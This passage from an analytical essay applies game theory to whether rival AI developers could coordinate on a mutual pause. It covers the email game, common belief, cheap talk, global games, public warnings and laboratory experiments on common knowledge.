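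This makes the 10% threshold from Ikaxas's model less encouraging. An executive who puts the danger at 11% is above the threshold and would want a mutual pause, but would hold back only if about 90% sure that the rival would too. Better evidence of danger gives a developer a reason to hold back and reduces the assurance it needs. A developer also needs less assurance if it could tolerate the rival winning. If losing is worth 0 instead of −1, the required assurance falls from 81% to 69% at a danger of 12%, and from 44% to 29% at 20%.

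### A warning by email

Talking to the rival may not provide this assurance, as a story that computer scientists tell about two generals suggests. In the version in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), the generals are camped on opposite hilltops. They win if both attack while the enemy is unprepared, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is prepared, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. If neither general accepts any risk of attacking alone, they never attack, because whoever sends the last message cannot know that it arrived.

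Few people insist on zero risk, and a developer that needs 81% assurance accepts some. But in 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with his "electronic mail game" that the problem can persist even among such players. In a version with the two developers as players, the danger is either 5% or 12%, and both start out thinking these equally likely. A runs tests that reveal which it is. If the danger is 5%, A sends nothing. If it is 12%, A's computer emails B, B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to one in every hundred.

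1. Suppose B receives nothing. Either the danger is 5% or A's email went astray, and the first is 99% likely. At 5% B does better to build whatever A does, so B builds.
2. Suppose A finds a danger of 12%, emails B and hears nothing back. Either the email or the confirmation went astray. The email is slightly more likely to have done so (50.25%), because B's computer would have sent a confirmation only if the email had arrived. A therefore sees at most a 49.75% chance that B will refrain. It needs 81%, so it builds.
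3. Suppose B receives the email, but its confirmation gets no reply. Probably the confirmation went astray, which puts A in the position described in step 2, where it builds. So B builds too.
4. Suppose A receives one confirmation and then nothing. Probably its own last message went astray, which puts B in the position described in step 3. So A builds.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After seventeen confirmations, the developers have many orders of mutual knowledge that the danger is 12%, but they still build, just as they would have if they had never communicated.

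Rubinstein himself noted that we would expect real people to behave very differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to avoid this result. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that long exchanges don't happen if sending messages or attending to them takes effort. The philosopher Harvey Lederman instead attributes the result to the assumption that it is common knowledge that both players are perfectly rational. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other would cooperate even against its own interest, a few messages can be enough for them to coordinate. Similarly, a reputation for being slightly more conscientious than self-interest requires could help AI developers coordinate.

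The result also depends on how large the danger is. If the tests reveal a danger of 20% instead of 12%, the reasoning fails at step 2. A then needs only 44% assurance, so if B refrains whenever it receives a warning, A does better to refrain even without a confirmation. The reasoning starts to fail when the required assurance drops to about one half, at a danger of about 18%. At that point the risk-dominant choice, meaning the better one if the other player is equally likely to build or refrain, switches from building to refraining. The same threshold matters when developers form slightly different private estimates of the danger.

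### When nearly common knowledge is enough

The developers can solve their problem at 12% by communicating less. Suppose A sends one email and B's computer sends no reply. A is 99% sure that B has the warning, well above the 81% it needs, and when B receives the email, it knows that A knows the danger. If each expects the other to act on the warning, both refrain. A no longer takes silence as a sign that its email may have been lost, because it wasn't expecting a reply.

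The two cases differ in their level of common belief, a concept introduced in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989). A fact is common belief at level x if everyone thinks it at least x likely, everyone thinks it at least x likely that everyone does, and so on. (The paper calls this common p-belief, but p already stands for the chance of catastrophe here.) When the single email arrives, the danger is common belief at level 99%. Morris and Shin show that with automatic confirmations, it never becomes common belief even at level 50%, however many messages get through.

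Suppose a finite game has an equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching alone. The main result, which Morris and Shin explain informally, is that if this equilibrium exists when the payoffs are common knowledge, it also exists when they are common belief at some level below 100%. For two developers who know the danger and doubt only what the other knows, that level is the required assurance. At a danger of 12%, joint restraint is possible if the danger is common belief at level 81%.

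*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) also gives a way to check for common belief without considering infinitely many orders of belief. It is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, leaves each player at least x sure that it has happened and at least x sure of the fact in question. A joint briefing would qualify if everyone attends and finds it convincing.

When the required level is below one half, even poor communication is usually enough. Suppose both developers start with the same beliefs and think it 99% likely that the danger is 20%. A bound that Morris and Shin report then implies at least a 95% probability that the danger is common belief at the required level of 44%, whatever messages the developers exchange. At a danger of 12% they have no such guarantee, and how they communicate matters a lot.

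Informing everyone at once helps people coordinate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if the messages are reliable enough, even though neither knows that the other has heard. Meetings that include only some of the players are less useful. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that Rubinstein's problem can persist among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

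The political scientist Michael Chwe makes a related point about revolts. Suppose four people will each join a revolt if at least three take part. If they stand in a square and each talks only to two neighbours, everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves. Yet nobody joins, because nobody can be sure that the neighbours also know of enough willing people. If three of them all talk to each other, those three revolt. By the same logic, after a series of private calls between AI executives, every company could know that the others are willing to pause but still be unwilling to rely on it.

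Lederman argues that people never have strict common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Alice can't rule out that the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, Bob couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down to any height. Other philosophers dispute the argument, and Lederman himself thinks people can coordinate without common knowledge. The results on common belief also suggest that they can, so a weaker form of premise 2 can still hold.

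Agreeing on a pace is harder for developers than agreeing on a simple halt. Morris and Shin imagine that the two generals want to meet on a long street, at an open-air bar at one end if the weather is dry and at a restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather and the other relies on a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time. If they can stop anywhere along the street, then in every equilibrium they meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Each general moves slightly towards where the other would go after a wrong forecast, the other adjusts in response, and these adjustments continue until the weather no longer affects where they stop. The example assumes that each general cares only about matching the other's location. A developer has its own reasons to go more slowly when the danger is greater, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests that "stop if the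 danger is above 20%" is an easier rule to share than "slow down in proportion to the danger".

### Knowing the danger and knowing what others will do

Even perfect common knowledge may not produce restraint, because its effect depends on what the developers commonly know. They might have common knowledge that the danger is real, that each of them prefers joint restraint to a race, or that each of them will refrain.

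Suppose it is common knowledge that the danger is 20%, that both developers are rational, and that both prefer restraint to a race. Restraint is an equilibrium, but so is a race. If A expects B to build, A builds too, and B can work this out and builds for the same reason. Each has predicted the other correctly and chosen the best reply, so reasoning further about what the other knows gives neither a reason to stop.

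Premise 3 is true if the developers have common knowledge that both will refrain, but then it assumes the restraint it was supposed to explain. If they have common knowledge only of the danger and of each other's preferences, restraint is one of two equilibria, and something else has to determine whether they reach it. Common knowledge of conduct is also more than they need, because at a danger of 20% a developer will refrain if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will.

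Chwe's model has the same gap. When there are several equilibria, he assumes that the one with the most participation occurs. This is a reasonable way to study how networks affect revolts, but it takes for granted what premise 3 has to establish.

### What makes one equilibrium stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on where to meet. He thought they would probably find each other because each would look for a place that is obvious to both. Two people who each know the other loves cappuccino might both go to the coffee bar. Such a place is called a focal point, and people can find one without being able to say in advance what makes it stand out.

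Joint restraint is a good candidate for a focal point because it is the better equilibrium for both developers. But they are already racing, and past behaviour is one of the most common reasons to expect more of the same. Lewis's theory of convention deals with recurring problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, where drivers can expect others to do what they did before. Developers have no such precedent for jointly declining to build superintelligence.

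A focal point also has to be convincing enough. A spouse who guesses the wrong floor loses about the same whichever floor it is, so even a weak hint is worth following. A developer facing a 12% danger needs a hint strong enough to make it 81% sure that the other will hold back. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone, from risk dominance, which favours the one that is safer when players are unsure what others will do. In the running example, the two criteria conflict when the danger is between 10% and about 18%, because restraint is better for both developers but building is safer for each. Above 18%, both criteria favour restraint, and von Wendt's hope is much more plausible.

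### Promises

The developers could simply promise each other to refrain. In 1990 Aumann argued that such a promise may be worthless, even in a game where both players would like to keep it. His example was an assurance game with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B plays safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each player should cooperate only if at least 87.5% sure that the other will, so the game resembles the running example at a danger of about 11%. Suppose A has decided to play safe. A gets 8 if B cooperates and 7 if B does not, so A still wants B to cooperate and will still promise to cooperate itself. Since A would make this promise whatever it intended, B learns nothing from it. Gary Charness quotes Aumann in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* (1998) as saying that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about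 what the players will do".

The argument applies to the two developers at every level of danger. A developer that intends to build gets 1 − 10p if its rival refrains and −9p if its rival builds, so the rival's restraint is worth 1 − p to it. It therefore wants the rival to stop and has an incentive to claim that it is stopping too. By contrast, a driver at a crossing who intends to go wants the other driver to know it, so a wave of the hand is believable.

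Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a message "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A job applicant who would be miserable in work beyond her ability has no reason to exaggerate, so an employer can believe her. An applicant who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability will always claim high ability. The developer's promise is like the second applicant's claim. Farrell and Rabin add that rational people could always ignore cheap talk, even when their interests coincide, though they think it absurd to expect this of people who share a language.

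They accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would bring about cooperation anyway. One reason is that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. Suppose the danger is 12%, so that B will refrain only if it is at least 81% confident that A will too, and B is 70% confident. If every developer would promise to refrain, including those that intend to build, A's promise leaves B at 70%, and B builds. If half of those that intend to build would not lie, the promise raises B's confidence to about 82%, which is just enough for B to refrain. A modest amount of honesty can therefore change B's decision, but only if B was fairly trusting to begin with.

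A second reply is that a promise can change what the speaker wants to do. Above the 10% threshold, A has nothing to gain by deceiving a rival who trusts it, so A will want to keep its promise if it is confident that B will believe it. Aumann's problem arises because A may doubt that B trusts it. A then builds to protect itself, but still promises restraint in case B is more trusting than it seems. Promises are therefore most useful when the required assurance is low, because A can then keep its promise despite some doubt about whether B believed it.

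The timing of talk also matters. Schlag and Vida (2015) analyse talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions, and apply their theory to Aumann's game. A developer that is still undecided may be swayed by the prospect that its rival will believe it. But if it has secretly begun its final training run and will not stop, it will deny the run for the reason Aumann gave.

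## Private information and public warnings

Each AI company runs and interprets its own tests, so two companies that face the same danger will estimate it slightly differently. Premise 4 requires restraint to hold despite these differences. Suppose company A estimates the danger at 15% and knows that company B's estimate is within two percentage points of its own. A then knows that both estimates are well above 10%, the level at which joint restraint becomes worthwhile. But in theory, even differences this small can make joint restraint at 15% impossible.

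### How a small error spreads

The theory concerns global games, which are coordination games in which each player sees the true stakes with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme first analysed them in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In the running example, suppose each developer's estimate of the danger is wrong by up to one percentage point in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Each developer has only its own estimate to act on. Its rival's estimate is then within two points of its own and is equally likely to be higher or lower.

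1. A developer whose estimate is below 10% builds, whatever it expects from its rival.
2. A developer with an estimate of 10.5% would need to be 95% sure of its rival's restraint. But it sees a 28% chance that the rival's estimate is below 10%, so it can be at most 72% sure, and it builds. The same calculation rules out restraint at every estimate below about 11.1%.
3. A developer with an estimate of 11.5% can work this out, so it worries about a rival whose estimate is below 11.1%. It sees about a 31% chance of that and needs 86% assurance, so it builds too. This rules out restraint below about 11.9%.
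4. Further rounds raise the cutoff to 12.5%, 13.1% and so on, in smaller and smaller steps. The tenth round takes it past 15%.

The cutoff stops rising at 2/11, or about 18%. A developer whose test result is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival's result is equally likely to be above or below it. It can therefore be only 50% sure of the rival's restraint, which is just enough to justify its own restraint when the danger is 18%. Restraint also becomes the risk-dominant choice at this level. More accurate tests don't help, because even if the errors were at most a tenth of a point, the reasoning would reach the same cutoff after more rounds.

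Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player games with two choices, only the risk-dominant choice survives as the errors in the players' private information shrink towards zero. In their survey *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences. They add that van Damme has linked it to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks.

No executive will work through ten rounds of this reasoning, but Morris and Shin describe a shortcut to the same choice. A player estimates the stakes, assumes that every possible split of the other players between the two options is equally likely, and picks the better option. An executive who has no idea what a single rival will do would assume a 50% chance of restraint, and so would also hold back only above 18%.

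### Why restraint may fail above 18% too

Carlsson and van Damme's result would imply restraint above 18% only if, at some level of danger, restraint were the better choice whatever the rival did. The running example does not meet this condition. If it did, developers with estimates above that level would refrain. Those with estimates slightly below it would see a good chance that their rival would refrain, so they would refrain too, and this reasoning would spread to lower estimates just as the doubts spread to higher ones.

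In the basic model, when a rival builds, building is better than stopping by 1 − p, which reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain. The downward chain therefore cannot start. If every developer builds at every estimate, none gains by stopping alone, so universal racing remains an equilibrium however accurate the estimates are. Private errors therefore only hurt the prospects for restraint in this model. They rule out joint restraint between 10% and 18%, and above 18% universal racing is still possible, as it was without them.

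The model avoids this problem if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, and does so half the time when misaligned. Restraint is then better even against a racing rival when the danger exceeds 22%, so the reasoning can spread from both low and high levels of danger. Compared with building, refraining gains a developer 10p − 1 if its rival also refrains and loses it (1 − p)(1 − 4.5p) if the rival builds. The gain and loss are equal at a danger of about 13%. Developers whose private estimates have small errors would build below that point and refrain above it, without needing a promise or a focal point.

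A race could have the same effect if it made the first system sufficiently more dangerous. The repair is less convincing when the second system is unlikely to do harm. If a misaligned second system causes a catastrophe only 12% of the time, the danger must exceed about 93% for restraint to be best whatever the rival does. The downward chain would have to start there, and executives who consider a danger that high impossible have no reason to follow it.

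Roussel and colleagues' model satisfies the condition, because a state facing a bad enough catastrophe pauses even if its rival races. In their example with two equal states, a joint pause is stable when the catastrophe's severity is above 1.6, and each state pauses whatever the other does when it is above 8.9. If each state knew the severity only with a small private error, both would pause above about 2.9. Players with the running example's payoffs would also pause, since their severity is 4 on this scale. The guarantee disappears if a state that pauses has no chance of beating one that races.

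### What a public warning changes

So far the developers have had only private signals, which are information that one player has and the others cannot see. A government report on the danger would be a public signal, which every developer receives and knows the others receive. If the report is accurate enough, the doubts stop spreading. A developer whose own tests suggest a lower danger than the report will attribute most of the difference to error in its tests, and it will expect its rival's estimate to be close to the report's figure. Each can then rely on the other to do whatever both expect at that figure, so there are again several equilibria.

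Morris and Shin work out how accurate the public signal must be in an example from Carlsson and van Damme. Investing is worth θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if not, while not investing is worth 0. Let v be the standard deviation of the private errors and u that of the public error, both normally distributed. There is a single equilibrium for every value of the public signal if

(v² / u⁴) × (v² + u²) / (v² + 2u²) ≤ 2π,

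and otherwise there are several for some values of it. When the private signals are much the more accurate, this comes to roughly v ≤ 3.5u². If the public error halves, the private errors must therefore shrink to a quarter of their former size to keep the equilibrium unique.

A similar calculation applies to the developers in the repaired model, assuming a misaligned second system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the private estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points, the model has a single equilibrium when the public report has a standard error of 4 points, but several are possible when the report is as accurate as the private estimates.

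The effect of an accurate public warning depends on the level of danger. In the repaired model, when the danger is between 10% and 13%, a warning makes joint restraint possible, whereas private estimates alone would lead to a race. Between 13% and 22%, it makes a race possible again, whereas private estimates alone would lead to restraint. In the basic model, a race was always possible, so an accurate warning can only improve the chances of restraint. This supports von Wendt's emphasis on public understanding, especially for moderate dangers, although developers still need a reason to expect restraint once it is possible.

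Publicity matters even when there is only one equilibrium. Morris and Shin show that a public signal can strongly affect what people do even when it adds almost nothing to their own estimates, because each person still uses it to predict what the others will do. They cite Michael Chwe's finding that advertisers pay extra for large audiences like the Super Bowl's when people want a product partly because others have it, as with the Apple Macintosh, but not for products like batteries. By the same logic, executives who hear evidence of danger together should respond more strongly than if they had heard it separately. A public reassurance would work the same way and could encourage everyone to race.

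Developers cannot easily produce a public signal by telling each other what they have found. In Morris and Shin's example, two players can honestly share their private signals and invest whenever it is worthwhile, as long as a player who does not invest gains nothing from the other's investment. If such a player does gain, each wants to persuade the other to invest regardless, so they are no longer fully honest. AI developers are in this position, because even a developer that means to build wants its rival to refrain, and so has an incentive to exaggerate the danger. A warning from a body with no stake in the race would be more credible.

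### When public information does harm

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) found that more accurate public information can leave people worse off even if they use it rationally. In its model, many people each choose an action and want it to be close to both the true state of the economy and what others choose. Each person sees a public figure that everyone shares and a private figure of their own. The public figure is a better guide to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it moves them all in the same direction.

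Let m be the weight that people put on matching others, between 0 and 1, and measure a signal's precision as one divided by the square of its standard error. A small improvement in the public signal does harm when

public precision / private precision < (2m − 1)(1 − m).

A public signal can move people's actions further from the truth only if they care more about matching each other than about being right (m above one half). With m = 3/4 and private signals of precision 1, the average squared distance between actions and the truth is 1 when there is no public signal. Adding a public signal one eighth as precise as the private ones raises it to 1.33. The distance returns to 1 if the public signal is half as precise as the private ones, and falls to 0.68 if it is equally precise.

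In a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Lars Svensson (2006) objected that these figures support openness. He pointed out that the right-hand side of the condition is never more than one eighth, so making a public signal more precise can do harm only if the signal is less than one eighth as precise as a single person's private information. That is implausible for central banks, which spend far more on gathering data than any private forecaster.

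Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply again titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but gave an example in which errors overlap. Everyone's private signal contains the same mistake, perhaps because conventional wisdom is wrong. A central bank has two sources, one of which also contains that mistake. If the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources, the average squared error is 0.39. If it ignores the contaminated source, its estimate is less accurate but the average squared error falls to 0.35. This worry is more relevant to AI, because companies read the same papers and use similar tests. A panel that published their consensus would spread any shared mistake and make everyone more confident in it.

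Another objection is that the 2002 model gives coordination no value to society, because people who predict the others well gain only at the expense of those who predict badly. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, note that when Michael Woodford changed the model to make coordination valuable to society, better public information always helped. Joint restraint fits Woodford's version better, since both developers gain from it. Companies that match each other's release dates to protect their market shares are closer to the original.

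In earlier work, Cornand and Heinemann also proposed that a central bank release its best information to only some traders, to limit overreaction. Giving a warning to only some AI developers would defeat its purpose, because each developer needs to know that its rival has received it.

### Two laboratory tests

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compared public and private information in the laboratory and found only small differences in behaviour. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 15 students each. In every decision, a student chose between a safe option that paid 20 or 50 points and a risky one that paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, but only if enough others chose it too. The number required fell as Y rose. In most sessions,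 the risky option needed ten of the fifteen students when Y was 40 and seven when Y was 53. The researchers told students the exact value of Y in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each student saw a private figure that could be wrong by up to 10 points.

Almost everyone soon settled on a cutoff value above which they chose the risky option. The table gives the average value of Y above which groups succeeded with the risky option, for first-time participants under the most common rule.

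| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best cutoff for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Global-game prediction, private information | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed, private information | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Observed, public information | 40.5 | 52.8 |

When the safe option paid 20, the students came close to the prediction. When it paid 50, they cooperated much more than predicted, even with private information. Across all sessions, public information lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 points and did not make outcomes harder to predict.

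These results weaken both the pessimistic claim about private errors and the case for public warnings, because private and public information led to such similar behaviour. But the students made 80 decisions at each safe payoff and saw the results after every ten, whereas AI developers may get no practice. The game also met the condition that the running example fails, because when Y was high enough, a student who chose the risky option would succeed even if no one else chose it. The experiment therefore cannot show what people do when stopping alone is never worthwhile.

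In games where players face different payoffs, global-game theory and the 50–50 shortcut, or its equivalent for larger groups, can predict different choices. Heinemann (2024) tested such games in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* and found that the shortcut predicted people's choices better. Players seem to behave as if they had little idea what others would do, which doesn't require them to reason about each other's errors.

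Cornand and Heinemann tested the 2002 model with 288 participants in Strasbourg. They paired people at random and drew a number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Both members saw the same public hint, and each also saw a private hint. All the hints were accurate to within 10. Each participant chose a number, and their pay depended on how close it was to the true number and to their partner's choice. The table shows the weight participants gave to their private hint, with the rest going to the public one. The observed figures are averages from the twelve main sessions, using only the later rounds where the researchers split earlier rounds from later ones.

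| Weight on matching the partner | Predicted weight on the private hint | Observed weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 |

People relied more on the public hint as matching became more important, but less than the theory predicts. Even when only matching counted, and both could have earned the maximum by choosing the public number, they still gave their private hints some weight. Cornand and Heinemann think this is partly because participants reasoned only a couple of steps ahead and partly because they underestimated how much the public hint revealed about their partner's beliefs. If people generally reason this way, better public information always helps in the 2002 model. Executives may also underestimate how much a public warning tells them about their rivals, in which case the warning would coordinate them less than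 the theory predicts.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Companies also have private information about their progress, and revealing it can have very different effects from revealing the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes riskier when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When neither team knows its own or the other's capability, two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1 run a 50% risk of disaster.

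When both capabilities are public, the weaker team can try to overtake by cutting its safety, so the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than its lead to be sure of staying ahead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk. The average lead between two random teams is one third, so the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%. With half the enmity, the average risk rises from zero to about 42%.

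The effect of disclosure depends on what it reveals. With full enmity, a stronger team that learns it is more than 0.5 ahead becomes safer than if it had not known, but leads that large occur only a quarter of the time. Close races are the most dangerous, and Roussel and colleagues agree that the temptation to cut corners is greatest in them, citing Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) among others. They also conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

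In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, no developer can decline to build. The running example allows this, and a known gap between the developers changes how much trust each one needs. Suppose the danger is 20% and everyone knows that A would have a 90% chance of winning a race. If A refrains and B builds, A gives up a probable win, so A needs 59% assurance that B will refrain, instead of 44%. B needs only 14% because it would probably lose the race anyway.

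In Carlsson and van Damme's theory, risk dominance depends on both developers' positions, and the gap between them lowers the threshold for restraint from 18% to about 15%. If developers instead use the 50–50 shortcut, as Heinemann's participants tended to, B will refrain above about 12% but A only above about 24%. A company that learns it has a large lead might then be the one that refuses to stop.

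*AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if teams learn that ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for them to trust each other. But a company that warns the public by showing that its system can do something alarming also shows rivals what is possible and how far it has got. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by reporting only whether a company had stopped and keeping confidential what they learned about its capabilities.

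## Experiments on common knowledge

When two developers both know that the danger is 20%, restraint and a race are both equilibria, and theory alone is not enough to predict which will occur. In experiments with similar games, people usually cooperate more after hearing news together than after hearing it separately. But in some of these games, cooperation collapses even though everyone knows that everyone would gain from it.

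### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, offered people a choice between a safe profit from working alone and a higher one from working with a partner, which they would earn only if the partner chose the same. In the version described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the participant is a baker who can make buns for a butcher's hot dogs, and the butcher makes hot dogs only if they fetch a high enough price. Participants learned the day's price in one of four ways:

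- A messenger told the baker but not the butcher.
- The messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
- The messenger told both, and the butcher knew that the baker knew, but not that the baker knew this about the butcher.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with 1,033 participants. More of them risked working together after the loudspeaker announcement than after any of the messenger's visits. This was reasonable, because a butcher who doesn't know that the baker has heard the price will probably work alone, so the baker should too. Adding another level of knowledge only moves this doubt back a step, as in Rubinstein's email game. The loudspeaker removes the doubt, but working together and working alone are both still equilibria. Participants tended to choose the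 better one, working together, which supports premise 3, that common knowledge brings about cooperation and does not merely permit it.

Von Wendt takes his evidence from a review of such work, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues' *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (2019). The review covers many topics besides markets, including innuendo, moral condemnation and whether bystanders help a stranger. Bystanders are an awkward case for von Wendt because, if everyone in a crowd knows that everyone has seen someone collapse, each person can leave the helping to somebody else.

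The psychologist Steven Pinker, who worked on both the experiments and the review, extends the idea to subjects including political power, financial bubbles and laughter in his 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Pinker cites Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, which worked because every driver knew the date. Unlike a Swedish driver who stayed on the left after the switch, a developer facing a danger of 5% stands to gain by continuing to build after the others stop.

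### Do people really think in levels?

A loudspeaker announcement might coordinate people without any of them thinking about what others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon without thinking about other corals. To find out what people infer from a public event, the researchers gave 60 online participants short stories about Edward and Sally. In one version of a story, both watch a car crash from their shared garden. In another, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and says that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know she has been told.

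Participants rated how sure they were that Edward was having thoughts such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", with up to six layers of knowing. When both characters had watched the event together, average confidence was 88% for the event itself and 73% for the six-layer thought. The researchers then presented a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody can follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. When the characters had watched together, 63% said yes, compared with 23% when only Sally knew what the other had seen. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. The corresponding figures were 89.5% when the guards could see each other and 17.5% when each watched from hiding.

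This makes premise 2 easier to believe. Executives who sit through the same hearing will probably assume that the others understood it as they did, without working through the levels. But when each guard had watched from hiding, participants still gave 30% to 36% confidence to layered beliefs that the guard had no grounds to hold. Similarly, a privately alarmed executive could assume that rivals share the alarm when nobody has discussed it. The participants were judging stories, with no money at stake and no partner who could let them down, so the studies did not test whether they would act on these beliefs.

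### Six people and thirty cents

Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) tested groups of six instead of pairs in *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*. Each person had $0.30 and could put all of it into a common pot or keep it. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six, including those who had kept their money. If too few did, the contributors lost what they had put in. In the common knowledge condition, participants knew that everyone had read the same instructions about how many contributors the group needed. In the private knowledge condition, the instructions told each participant that only they knew this number for certain.

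Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, gives the share of people who contributed in each of three online experiments:

| | Participants | Common knowledge | Private knowledge | No minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 2,252 | 76% | 69% | 50% |
| Experiment 2 | 1,859 | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Experiment 3 | 1,469 | 83% | 78% | not tested |

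Common knowledge raised contributions each time, by five to seven percentage points. The private condition was a rather extreme comparison, because participants were told explicitly that the others might be uninformed. AI executives already know that their rivals have heard the warnings, so common knowledge would be a smaller change for them.

The version in which all six group members had to contribute is most like the developers' problem. If all six contributed, everyone received $0.60, but if even one did not, each contributor lost the whole $0.30. A person should therefore contribute only if there is at least a 50% chance that all five others will. In the first experiment, 78% contributed to this version under common knowledge and 65% under private knowledge. The researchers formed the groups at random afterwards, so the chance that all six members had contributed was about 23% under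 common knowledge and 8% under private knowledge. In the third experiment, where people were more cooperative, the chances were about 38% and 24%.

Common knowledge helped a lot in relative terms, but most groups would still have failed. Even at the highest cooperation rate observed, 85%, a contributor could expect about $0.27 on average, less than the $0.30 they could have kept. Von Wendt's argument needs every capable developer to refrain, and cooperation in the third experiment rose only from 79% to 85%, far short of that.

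In another version, the group needed only two contributors, and each participant was better off keeping the money whatever the others did. If exactly two people contributed, each gave $0.30 and got back $0.20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, yet 78% contributed under common knowledge and 70% under private knowledge, which casts doubt on what the participants were thinking. Perhaps they were being generous, or perhaps $0.30 was too little to think about carefully. Either way, common knowledge in these experiments did more than help participants coordinate on an outcome that everyone had reason to want.

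Deutchman and colleagues think that common knowledge works by making people surer of each other, and they have some evidence. In their second and third experiments, it raised participants' certainty about how many others would contribute by 9 and 10 points on a 100-point scale, and it had no clear effect of its own once the researchers controlled for these expectations. This fits the idea of required assurance well, but it doesn't establish causation, because people who have decided to be generous may expect others to be generous as a result.

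In *Children Use Common Knowledge to Solve Coordination Problems*, Deutchman and McAuliffe (2023) tested 133 American children aged six to nine and found that these children, too, were more willing to attempt a joint task when they and their partner had common knowledge of the reward.

### When one person can spoil it for everyone

In some games the whole group does only as well as its least cooperative member. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, compare this to getting a plane away on time, since it can't leave until the slowest of the fuelling, loading and boarding crews has finished. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7. In their version, a player earns 6 points plus the lowest number that anyone picks, minus the gap between their own number and the lowest. These are the payoffs for the two extreme choices:

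| | Someone else picks 1 | Everyone else picks 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You pick 1** | 7 | 7 |
| **You pick 7** | 1 | 13 |

Any outcome in which all players pick the same number from 1 to 7 is an equilibrium, and every player does best when they all pick 7.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of different sizes play such a game repeatedly. In every large group, the lowest number fell to 1 as the rounds went on. The players all knew the payoffs and could see that 7 was best for everybody. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that they were uncertain only about what the others would choose. If common knowledge of a shared interest were enough for cooperation, these groups should have stayed at 7.

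Group size accounted for most of the difference. Pairs who stayed together reached 7, while pairs whose members changed partners each round did slightly better than the large groups but never settled on a single number. If players could choose only 1 or 7, the payoffs above would make 7 the right choice whenever there was at least an even chance that nobody else would pick 1. A player in a pair would therefore need to be 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of fourteen whose members decide independently would need to be about 95% sure of each of the other thirteen.

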